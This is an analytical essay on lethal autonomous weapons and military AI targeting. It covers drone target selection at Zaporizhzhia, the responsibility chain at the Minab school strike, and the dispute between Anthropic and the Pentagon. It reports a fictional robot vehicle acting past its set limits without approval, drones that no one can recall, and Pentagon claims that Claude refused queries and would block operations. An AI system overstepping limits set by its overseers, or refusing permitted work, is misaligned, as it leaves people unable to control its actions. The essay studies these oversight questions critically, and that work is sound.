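Some drones also select the target. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, Ukraine's Saker Scout looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. One missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three civilians.

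Hindustan Times reports that the operators had designated no target, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that they directed the drone to a specific petrol station. Both accounts could be true if the operators chose the station and the software chose an object there, probably a propane tank. Both rely on a New York Times investigation, which drew on Ukrainian officers and specialists who had examined the wreckage. Investigators found a cheap Nvidia computer with unencrypted code in each of two drones, so they could read which kinds of object the software searched for.

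| Decision | Last-mile guidance | The Zaporizhzhia drone |
|---|---|---|
| Where to attack | Operator | Operators, before launch |
| What kind of object | Operator | Whoever prepared the software |
| Which particular object | Operator | Software |
| How to steer at the end | Software | Software |
| Whether to call it off | Operator, until the link drops | Nobody |

The Zaporizhzhia drone had fairly narrow limits set in advance, covering one place and apparently one kind of object. But such limits don't make a bad choice of target lawful, and this target was a petrol station, normally a civilian object, that stood among homes.

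### An empty stretch of sea and a town

A commander can restrict the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and can set conditions under which the weapon must abort. To choose these limits, she first needs to know what the weapon might attack by mistake.

If the weapon will scan *n* civilian objects and mistakes each for a target with probability *f*, it will make *n* × *f* false matches on average. If *f* is one in 1,000, that average is 0.002 in a stretch of sea with two fishing boats and 3 in a town with 3,000 vehicles. The same software would therefore make 1,500 times as many false matches in the town, on average.

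A cap on the number of attacks limits the total damage but doesn't make the first attack any more likely to hit a real target. Suppose each place also contains one real target, and the weapon meets matches in random order and attacks the first one. With a cap of one attack, it hits something civilian in about 0.1 per cent of missions at sea and about 68 per cent of missions in the town.

A commander has to set the weapon's search area and duration together because civilians move. If she last saw a stretch of sea ten minutes before launch and the weapon searches it for 20 minutes, a boat has half an hour to arrive. At 20 kilometres an hour it covers 10 kilometres, so she needs that much clear water around the search area. No such margin is possible in a town, because someone can step out of a door in a second.

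| Limit | Empty sea | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Listed classes of warship | One military vehicle that a person has designated |
| Area | A box with 10 kilometres of clear water around it | The spot where the operator can see the vehicle |
| Duration | 20 minutes, after which the weapon disarms itself | Seconds |
| Number of attacks | No more than the warships already seen | One |
| Abort if | An unidentified vessel appears or the position becomes uncertain | The weapon loses its lock or someone comes close |

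In the town, the limits are so tight that a person chooses the vehicle and the software only steers the weapon to it, which is called last-mile guidance. The limits on defence against drones over the same town can be looser, because few civilian objects look like attack drones and the authorities can close the airspace, though debris may still fall on people.

Abort conditions also depend on what the weapon can detect. An order to abort when people are nearby won't protect a family under a tree if the camera can't see through the leaves.

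### Two bans that the Red Cross recommends

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants these weapons used only where civilians are absent and supervised by people who can intervene in time. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) describes the ICRC as vehemently opposed to AI weapons with no humans involved.

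The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from how commanders set limits. The commander at sea could choose her box only because she had some idea of what the weapon might misidentify as a warship. If the weapon kept learning after launch, her tests might no longer apply. Every vision model makes some errors, so it is hard to decide how unpredictable a weapon must be to be banned. A workable rule would probably need to set a maximum error rate and list the conditions in which the developer had measured the weapon's error rate.

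A ban on targeting people makes sense because a person's legal status can change in a moment with little change in his appearance. The ban would cover the Saker Scout's infantry category. The last recommendation, on supervision, is the hardest to reconcile with this section's cases, because nobody can intervene when a drone has no antenna, whatever limits were set in advance.

### Control before activation

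Wood (2026), a philosopher writing in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, disagrees that control needs supervision. He argues that people can secure both control and responsibility before they activate a weapon, even if they can neither watch it nor recall it afterwards. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People control many devices without supervising them. Someone who sets an office thermostat controls the temperature all day. If a sick colleague visits and the room is too cold for him, the fault lies with the person who forgot to change the setting.
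2. Soldiers already use weapons in this way. Nobody can recall a long-range shell, and an anti-tank mine may explode long after the soldier who laid it has left.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon can narrow what it might do by choosing its hardware, the place and time, and the features that a target must have.
4. If the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee its effects within those limits, its attacks carry out the user's own decision. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".
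5. The user therefore controls the weapon and is responsible for its attacks, including mistakes whose risk he knowingly took.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A careful user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night when farmers are at home. The user can also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree. A bulldozer is big, loud and heavy enough to pass the other three tests, so a camera helps where another vibration sensor would add almost nothing.

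Wood also thinks that decision-support software can leave people with less control than an autonomous weapon does. On this view, an analyst who accepts whatever the software recommends is no longer using his own judgement, while the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the attack beforehand. The experiments on automation bias support the point about analysts, but nothing forces a commander to think before launch. She can accept a default search area as quickly as an analyst clicks "approve", and software may well have proposed the area.

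Wood's argument works better for responsibility than for safety. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still controls his gun but is using it with gross negligence. In that sense the operators at Zaporizhzhia were also in control, which is a good answer to anyone who blames the software for the deaths. But in the same sense, a weapon can be under control and still be very likely to kill civilians. Wood acknowledges that his argument removes one objection to these weapons and doesn't justify using them. He assumes users who act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field.

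The argument depends mostly on step 4. A user can learn that a radar profile fits both tanks and bulldozers. Listing everything that a neural network might misclassify as a tank is much harder, and users can't choose limits to prevent mistakes they don't foresee.

In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, responsibility for judgement is shared. Developers build it into the training data and the interface, commanders set the area, targets and time, and operators guide, observe and terminate attacks where they can. The article considers the commander's limits potentially more effective than a last-minute intervention, but cautions that no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Residents of Zaporizhzhia have begun hanging plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones won't recognise them, according to the Slovenian report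 *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. An army could also fool drones by making a civilian lorry look like a launcher.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro argues for control through design and responds to people who think combat is too varied for any model. He asks why one person under great stress would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data. The person may be no better at identifying the object, but she may realise that she doesn't understand what she is looking at, and wait. Designers can imitate this by making the weapon abort when a scene differs too much from its training data. They have to build and test this feature deliberately, because image classifiers can give high confidence scores to things unlike anything in their training data.

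### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the concept of control with command. It argues that direct supervision needs radio links that an enemy can attack and fits badly with the way many armies work. Under mission command, an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to them. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines the same kind of orders, called "advance control directives". They credit the term to an earlier paper by Devitt, who based the idea on the instructions that patients write about their future medical care.

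In a fictional example of limits set in advance, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without the commander's approval, which he gives once the message arrives.

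Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the disciplined initiative of a good subordinate. For an ambulance they are probably right, because waiting beside the tree could kill the patient. But the 5 per cent limit failed as soon as the commander was out of reach, which is exactly when an advance limit on a weapon has to work. If a munition follows an escaping launcher across a bridge, out of its search area and into a village, later approval does not help the villagers.

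A commander who gives such orders should therefore mark each limit as hard or soft. A limit can be soft if breaking it mainly endangers the mission, as with speed or altitude. Limits on target type, area, duration and the number of attacks should be hard. A weapon should also be allowed to do less when it loses contact, whereas the vehicle in the story gets more freedom.

### A truce, a white flag and the wrong country

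Limits set in advance work fairly well despite changing circumstances if the weapon operates only for a short time. If, for example, there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour of something that would make the attack wrong, such as a truce or the arrival of refugees, the risk is about 1 per cent for a weapon that searches for half an hour and about 38 per cent for one that waits for a day.

Surrender is much harder to deal with. Soldiers who give up, or who are too badly wounded to fight, are no longer lawful targets. But if a tank's crew raise their hands, the tank still matches the area, time and radar profile set in advance. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, quoted in the Slovenian report, says that a drone pilot, unlike an algorithm, can hesitate at the last moment.

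A defender of advance limits can fairly argue that a missile fired at a distant warship need not be able to accept surrender, since a shell can't either and the law doesn't forbid shelling a position because someone there may be about to give up. The argument is much weaker for a drone that attacks individual soldiers at close range, because anyone watching its camera would see if they raised their hands. Programming the drone to abort when it detects a white flag would help only if it detected flags reliably, and the enemy would have a reason to hang white cloth on every tank. The simplest solution is to exclude people from the weapon's permitted targets.

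On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, one theory in the Latvian military is that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming. If so, the drones stayed within their limit on target type but not their limit on area. A limit on area is only as reliable as the drone's positioning. A drone should therefore check its position by two independent methods, such as satellite signals and images of the terrain, and abort if they disagree.

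The fatal error at Zaporizhzhia was in the drone's steering, which failed to take it around a building, according to The Insider. A commander therefore has to consider everything along the flight path as well as what the weapon may aim at.

Nobody can write a rule for every such surprise, but a commander can limit the damage. Wood's simplest limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away, even if its software fails completely. The number of weapons matters too, because copies of the same software share the same faults. If a force launches 100 drones with a limit of one attack each, a single fault could cause 100 wrongful attacks. Launching five first and checking the results would reveal some faults after at most five wrongful attacks.

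### Britain and NATO consider relaxing the rule

In May 2026 Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was consistent with government policy, which since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

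He may be right, because the phrase doesn't specify how much involvement is needed or when. *Killing By Code*, by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, calls it "vague to the point of meaninglessness". NATO's wording, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" (as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army site), is no more precise. Britain told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. If setting limits beforehand counts as involvement, Britain could build the weapon for the empty sea without contradicting that statement.

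The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) followed on 30 June. According to the aviation blog MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), the plan foresees at least some future weapons making targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax such constraints.

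Supporters of a change say adversaries won't wait for human approval and that jamming can make it impossible. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that autonomous weapons can also reduce the risk to British personnel and operate where an enemy denies access, as UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports.

Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could put significant pressure on the legal frameworks for responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that AI targeting can erode moral restraint. It cites an estimate that one system could let small army teams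 make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to discover that a limit was too loose.

The argument from adversaries is convincing for air defence but less so for attacks on the ground. Last-mile guidance already deals with much of the jamming problem while a person still chooses the target, and an enemy being willing to let software choose isn't evidence that doing so wins battles. An exception "when required" could therefore cover only incoming fire and perhaps warships in empty water, with published limits for each. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and transparency about how the forces use AI.

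Pollard kept to existing policy in his answer. He said that people must remain responsible and accountable for the use of force, and that Britain had joined the UN consensus on preparing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Britain had previously considered existing law sufficient.

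## Assigning responsibility from developer to commander

Officials in Washington, London and Geneva promise that people will stay responsible for what military AI does. That promise is hard to test until someone specifies which people are responsible and in what sense. An analyst can cause a wrongful strike without deserving blame, a commander can lose her post over a strike that was not a crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no court could convict anyone.

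### Five tests for one wrongful strike

Suppose staff thought the building on the target list was a command post, but after the strike it turns out to have been a clinic.

Causal responsibility depends on whether the strike would still have happened without a given act or omission. An analyst who never opened the newest photograph is causally responsible if it showed the clinic's sign and seeing it would have led her to stop the nomination. So is the colleague who filed the photograph in the wrong folder. A dozen people often meet this test, and it gives no way to divide responsibility for the harm among them. It can also be that nobody meets it. If two target lists contained the same false entry, correcting only one would not have prevented the strike, so neither list-keeper counts as having caused it.

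Moral responsibility also depends on what a person could know. Philosophers usually hold a person responsible only if her actions contributed to the outcome and she understood enough about the situation (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026, *Don't blame me*). The analyst is to blame if the photograph was in her file and she had time to open it, but probably not if it was in a system she could not reach.

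Criminal responsibility requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), the usual standard is intent and knowledge, so a crew that honestly believed the clinic was a command post has not committed the crime of attacking civilians. Additional Protocol I treats certain unlawful attacks as grave breaches if someone commits them "wilfully". According to the Red Cross's commentary, this includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence.

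UN investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target in the strike on the school at Minab "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This finding concerns the United States rather than a named officer, and a criminal court needs far more than reasonable grounds to convict.

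Disciplinary responsibility arises when someone breaks an order or falls short of the standard for the post. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision. She still loses her command, and the Navy doesn't have to prove that she knew anything, because her job was to build a crew that could sail safely without her.

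However, an inquiry is unlikely to identify misconduct if that is outside its scope. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and the Army's investigation recommended no disciplinary action. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* cites an official who said the investigation covered only the facts of the attack, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry.

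A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where the case demands it. State responsibility is the easiest kind to establish on paper, but it is among the hardest to enforce because a state can usually refuse to appear before an international court.

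### When a commander answers for subordinates

The law has a separate rule for commanders whose subordinates commit crimes. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, a superior is responsible if she knew, or had information that should have enabled her to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures within her power to prevent or repress it.

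Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers commanders who have effective control of their forces. A prosecutor has to show that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes, that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or refer them for prosecution, and that the crimes resulted from her failure to control her forces properly. The prosecutor has to prove more against most civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

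The two texts could give different results for a commander whose analysts recklessly approve names without looking at the evidence. If a report of this is sitting unread in her inbox, she had the information, and both tests probably count against her. If no report exists because she never asked for one, she may escape liability under the Protocol, but a court that applies "should have known" could still convict her. A force that keeps no statistics on wrong nominations therefore gives its commanders some legal protection, which is a good reason to make the statistics compulsory.

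AI fits awkwardly into this doctrine because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Software can't commit a crime, and an analyst who makes an honest mistake hasn't committed one. A wrongful strike that results from several small errors may therefore involve no crime for the commander to answer for. If she approved the strike herself, the prosecutor wouldn't need the doctrine, and a court would examine her own knowledge and intent.

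Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. The court could normally hear a case about a strike in Iran only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States can veto a referral. American personnel are much more likely to face a court-martial, which can also punish negligent dereliction of duty.

### One strike, seven roles

These tests all apply after the strike, but each person in the chain needs to know beforehand which decision is theirs. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, proposes a "responsibility matrix" that links every stage of a system's life, from data collection to review after an attack, to identifiable people or teams. He would store the matrix in the system's logs. These people must be accountable and also "empowered to act", a requirement that many official statements about responsibility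 omit.

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, distinguish integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, from the developers who create it and the users who work with it. They write about decisions to go to war, but targeting staffs need integrators too. Their example of what happens without integrators is the Signal chat in which senior American officials discussed an impending operation in Yemen. A journalist was in the group because one official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked how the app would behave on an ordinary phone.

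The following table assigns responsibility for each decision in a strike on the suspected command post, which software nominated as a target. It assumes a chain of command organised roughly like the American one.

| Role | Decision owned | Authority needed | Information needed | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Whether the building's entry is fit to use | To correct or suspend the entry in every system that copies it | Age of the evidence, and any report of changes at the site | Head of the agency that keeps the database |
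| Developer | Whether the software is fit for the stated use | To withhold a release and warn users | Error rates in similar conditions | The contracting office, and a court if it breaks the contract |
| Integrator | Which data and warnings reach which screen | To demand a missing connection or block an unsafe one | How staff really use the software | The programme office and independent testers |
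| Analyst | Whether the evidence supports the nomination | To reject it without penalty | The original sources, with time to read them | The headquarters' intelligence chief |
| Legal adviser | What advice to give on lawfulness | To reach the commander directly | The analyst's file, with the doubts left in | The senior military lawyer |
| Approving commander | Whether to strike | To refuse, delay or ask for more | Expected civilian harm, open doubts and how staff checked the file | A superior commander and the military courts |
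| Operator | Whether to release the weapon or hold | To hold on their own initiative | Late changes at the target | The unit commander and the military courts |

Each row should list one name per shift. People can share the work on a decision, but if three analysts are jointly responsible for vetting a building, each can reasonably assume that another has opened the photograph.

The table's authority and information columns matter more than its names. If a headquarters gives its analysts 20 seconds per target, an analyst named in the table no longer has time to read the sources, so her row is no longer accurate. Responsibility should then pass to whoever could have restored the missing time or information and didn't, in this case the officer who set the pace. This rule also gives senior officers a reason to fill the gaps beforehand.

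### Who owned the decisions at Minab

Officials describing the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that an accumulation of small decisions led to the strike on the school. Their account does not identify who was responsible for most of the chain of seven roles.

| Role | What public accounts establish | Who held it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The database still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site | Unassigned |
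| Developer | Palantir built Maven, and denies any duty to find faults in the intelligence | Known, but the extent of its duty is in dispute |
| Integrator | An analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site sat in a system with no link to the main database | Unassigned |
| Analyst | Someone noticed the changes in 2019, but who vetted the site in 2026 is not public | Unassigned for 2026 |
| Legal adviser | Lawyers traditionally take part in the process, but none has been publicly linked to this target | Unassigned |
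| Approving commander | US Central Command, under Admiral Brad Cooper, carried out the attack | Command known, approving officer not |
| Operator | A crew launched two Tomahawk missiles | Unassigned |

"Unassigned" means that the public doesn't know who held the role, though investigators may have every name. The integrator's row is the most troubling because quite possibly no one ever held that role. The analyst in 2019 did what people hope a human reviewer will do. Someone should have been responsible for getting the analyst's note to the people who choose targets, but no public account suggests that anyone was.

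The table omits the clearest assignment of responsibility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because someone decided not to involve the team in planning. It is unclear whether a reviewer would have raised concerns about the site.

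That uncertainty means the causal test isn't met for this one strike, but it doesn't excuse the decision. Suppose such reviews catch 30 per cent of the wrong targets that reach them. Without reviews, out of every 100 wrong targets, all 100 get through instead of 70, an increase of 43 per cent, yet a review would probably have missed any given one of them. If people were responsible only for provable effects on a particular strike, those who remove safeguards would almost never be held responsible. The person who makes such cuts should therefore have to answer for the added risk.

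Accountability, covered in the last column of the first table, is also weak in this case. Cooper ordered the investigation of a strike by his own command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the congressional elections at the earliest, although officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could avoid that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished.

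### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that once weapons are autonomous enough, they will cause some harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument for such a "responsibility gap" in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft acts for its own reasons, which it arrived at by learning from experience, and not because of a malfunction.

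Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong people, and because it keeps learning, they can't predict or control what it does. The commander sent the aircraft out but didn't choose this target, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame him. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow adds that fighting justly requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths. Since none of the three can fairly be blamed, he concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

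The argument is valid for the machine that Sparrow describes, but current systems are not much like it. Maven recommends targets to people who can refuse them. A loitering munition matches shapes and has no reasons of its own. Many cases fall between programmers who can't predict anything and a commander who controls everything. In these cases, people can foresee roughly how often a system will fail and decide whether that is acceptable.

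One group of replies builds on this. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon knowing that it may go wrong has accepted the risk, as the owner of a dangerous dog has. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without any other causal link to its actions. Wood's case for control before activation belongs to the same group.

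Sparrow objected that it is unfair to blame commanders for choices they can't control, even if they signed off on using the system. The objection's force depends on the kind of responsibility. It seems strong against a prison sentence, but an officer who accepts a command already accepts that she may lose it for something that happened while she slept. Volunteering for that risk is enough to justify dismissal and perhaps moral blame, though criminal liability should still depend on what she knew.

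Filler argues instead that institutions create the responsibility gap. If nobody can answer for a strike, he says, someone deliberately or negligently set up the chain that way. He compares layers of computation and confidence scores to a "moral car wash" that leaves leaders feeling that the violence was technically authorised and not really theirs. He also thinks a commander who refuses to use AI is responsible for the additional harm if a well-constrained system would harm fewer civilians than the slower human process she prefers.

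The Minab case supports Filler's diagnosis, since nearly everything that reportedly went wrong there was an institutional choice about staffing, databases or tempo. It gives less support to the hope that institutions will therefore answer for their failures. A state can pay compensation and change its procedures without finding any individual guilty, but it can also leave its report unpublished. In July, President Trump said he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

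The gap in criminal law existed before AI. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules, and soldiers have always killed people by honest mistake. AI may make such cases more common by spreading one decision over many more people, some of them programmers who never hear of the strike. That is a reason to strengthen the forms of disciplinary and state responsibility that don't require a guilty mind.

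### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to turn the worry about responsibility gaps into design requirements. They set two conditions for control, neither of which requires a person to stand next to the machine.

Their tracking condition requires the whole system, including its people and procedures, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. If a commander's reasons include sparing schools, a building's status on the target list must change when it becomes a school. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for the results.

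Both conditions seem to have failed at Minab. Nothing suggests that anyone in Central Command wanted to attack a school, but the fact that the building was a school never affected its place on the list. Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is not clear why. A person who is wrong about what the software checks doesn't understand its capabilities. However many people signed off, the tracing condition was met only if someone else with influence over the strike understood those capabilities.

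A designer can test for tracking by changing a fact, such as adding a school to a copy of the database, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Tracing is harder to check because it depends on what people know and understand. It is also easy to satisfy, since one well-informed engineer who knows that others may blame her could be enough for a system that ten thousand soldiers misunderstand. The condition is more useful if a force checks, for each row of the table, whether the named person understands the part of the system that affects his or her own decision.

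### The operator as crumple zone

After a failure, attention tends to fall on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its builders.

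One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had flown mostly with automation suddenly had to take over in a confusing situation and made serious errors. Blaming the crash only on "pilot error" leaves out how the cockpit's design and years of automated flying made those errors more likely. The Navy's first explanation of the McCain collision, which blamed the crew, had the same defect.

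Filler sees a similar shift in armies, where claims of insufficient knowledge weaken responsibility at the top and concentrate it at the bottom. The analysts who handled the Minab file in February 2026 are the obvious people to blame, and some of them may deserve it. An inquiry can guard against unfairness by comparing the blame each role receives with the time, information and authority it had. If most of the blame falls on the people who had the least of all three, that suggests the inquiry stopped too early.

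The crumple zone concept can also become an excuse, because every officer facing blame has a motive to blame the software. An operator is not a crumple zone if he had a clear picture of the situation, enough time and a working abort button but did not use them.

### Why a log of clicks doesn't settle it

A log can make a crumple zone worse, because it usually ends with the name of the person who pressed "approve". Suppose an entry shows that a major approved the strike on the clinic at 14:02. The entry establishes a causal link between her and the strike, but very little else. The interface may have shown her the warning or hidden it two screens down. She may have had the authority to refuse, or she may have been under a standing order to approve anything that scored above 0.9, in which case the officer who wrote the order made the real decision.

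Logs also record acts much better than omissions. The important events at Minab were omissions, such as not updating an entry or not connecting two systems, and these leave no record. To find an omission, an investigator has to know who was supposed to act, and can learn that only from a table of responsibilities drawn up beforehand.

Filler distinguishes traceability, a technical property of records, from accountability, which means that a person must answer for the consequences. He still thinks AI could improve accountability, since a system can preserve the options a commander rejected far more reliably than human memory. He is right, provided that someone outside the commander's staff can read the records and has the power to act on them.

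### An experiment with greyed-out options

A click also means less if the screen offered no other option. Faas and colleagues tested how people judge their own responsibility when software restricts their choices. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after checking the data. Participants watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each, a problem such as bad weather or a broken camera arose after 30 seconds, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. The video then stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

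A simulated AI marked some actions as unsafe and greyed them out. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one available, and it never removed the correct one. In the tenth flight, however, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about responsibility on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt that they had known less. The ratings did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. The single-option group made the best decisions in the first nine flights, as expected, since their only option was the correct one. Narrowing six options to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

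Faas and colleagues find this result fairly hopeful, because designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility as long as a meaningful choice remains. A less comfortable reading is that the sense of responsibility followed the appearance of choice. Nobody in any group could have prevented the tenth crash, but those who had several useless buttons felt more responsible than those who had one. An army could therefore make its officers feel responsible, and look responsible in the log, by adding an option that changes nothing. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices".

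The experiment measured feelings about a parcel drone among people with no training and nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may be very different in a targeting cell. It also doesn't establish who was actually responsible. The findings about blame for the AI are unreliable because the paper's abstract reports no change between groups, while its results section reports a significant one.

Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. By contrast, doing nothing about a building on a target list is usually safe. An approval screen with one recommended strike and a "reject" button can therefore offer a real choice, unless rejection merely sends the same target to the next officer.

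### Palantir and the limits of a disclaimer

Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that "this is not our role to decide life or death" and that responsibility "always remains with the military organization", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. After Minab, Bloomberg reported, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

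Much of this is reasonable. Palantir didn't choose the target and couldn't have stopped the missiles. Two people familiar with its contracts say the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. A supplier that shared responsibility for each strike would also want a say in it, which few armies or voters would welcome.

But a disclaimer can transfer a duty only to someone who knows about it. The same two people said that military users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract, and some staff at Central Command evidently believed that Maven would catch stale intelligence. Palantir employs former senior military officials inside the command's headquarters to keep the software running. It is not publicly known whether any of them were aware of this mistaken belief. If they were, the company should have corrected it, even if the contract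 did not require it to.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. How quickly Palantir added them suggests that the check was feasible before the war. That doesn't make Palantir liable for not having built it earlier, because the Pentagon could have ordered it and apparently hadn't. It does raise the question of why the people who wrote the requirements didn't ask for it.

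A supplier can fairly leave the decision to strike to the army, but it should still tell users what the software does not check, give error rates with the conditions in which testers measured them, announce changes before they take effect and open its records to investigators. IBTimes Australia mentions reports that Maven classifies targets correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for experienced analysts. An officer can't do much with such a figure without knowing the type of target, the terrain and the weather.

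### Anthropic's limits on use

Anthropic took nearly the opposite position and tried to keep some control over how the military uses its model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude the model from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department.

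The Pentagon's main argument is that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusals to answer questions from one agency's researchers and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC in November that the terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description goes well beyond the two prohibitions in the court's account.

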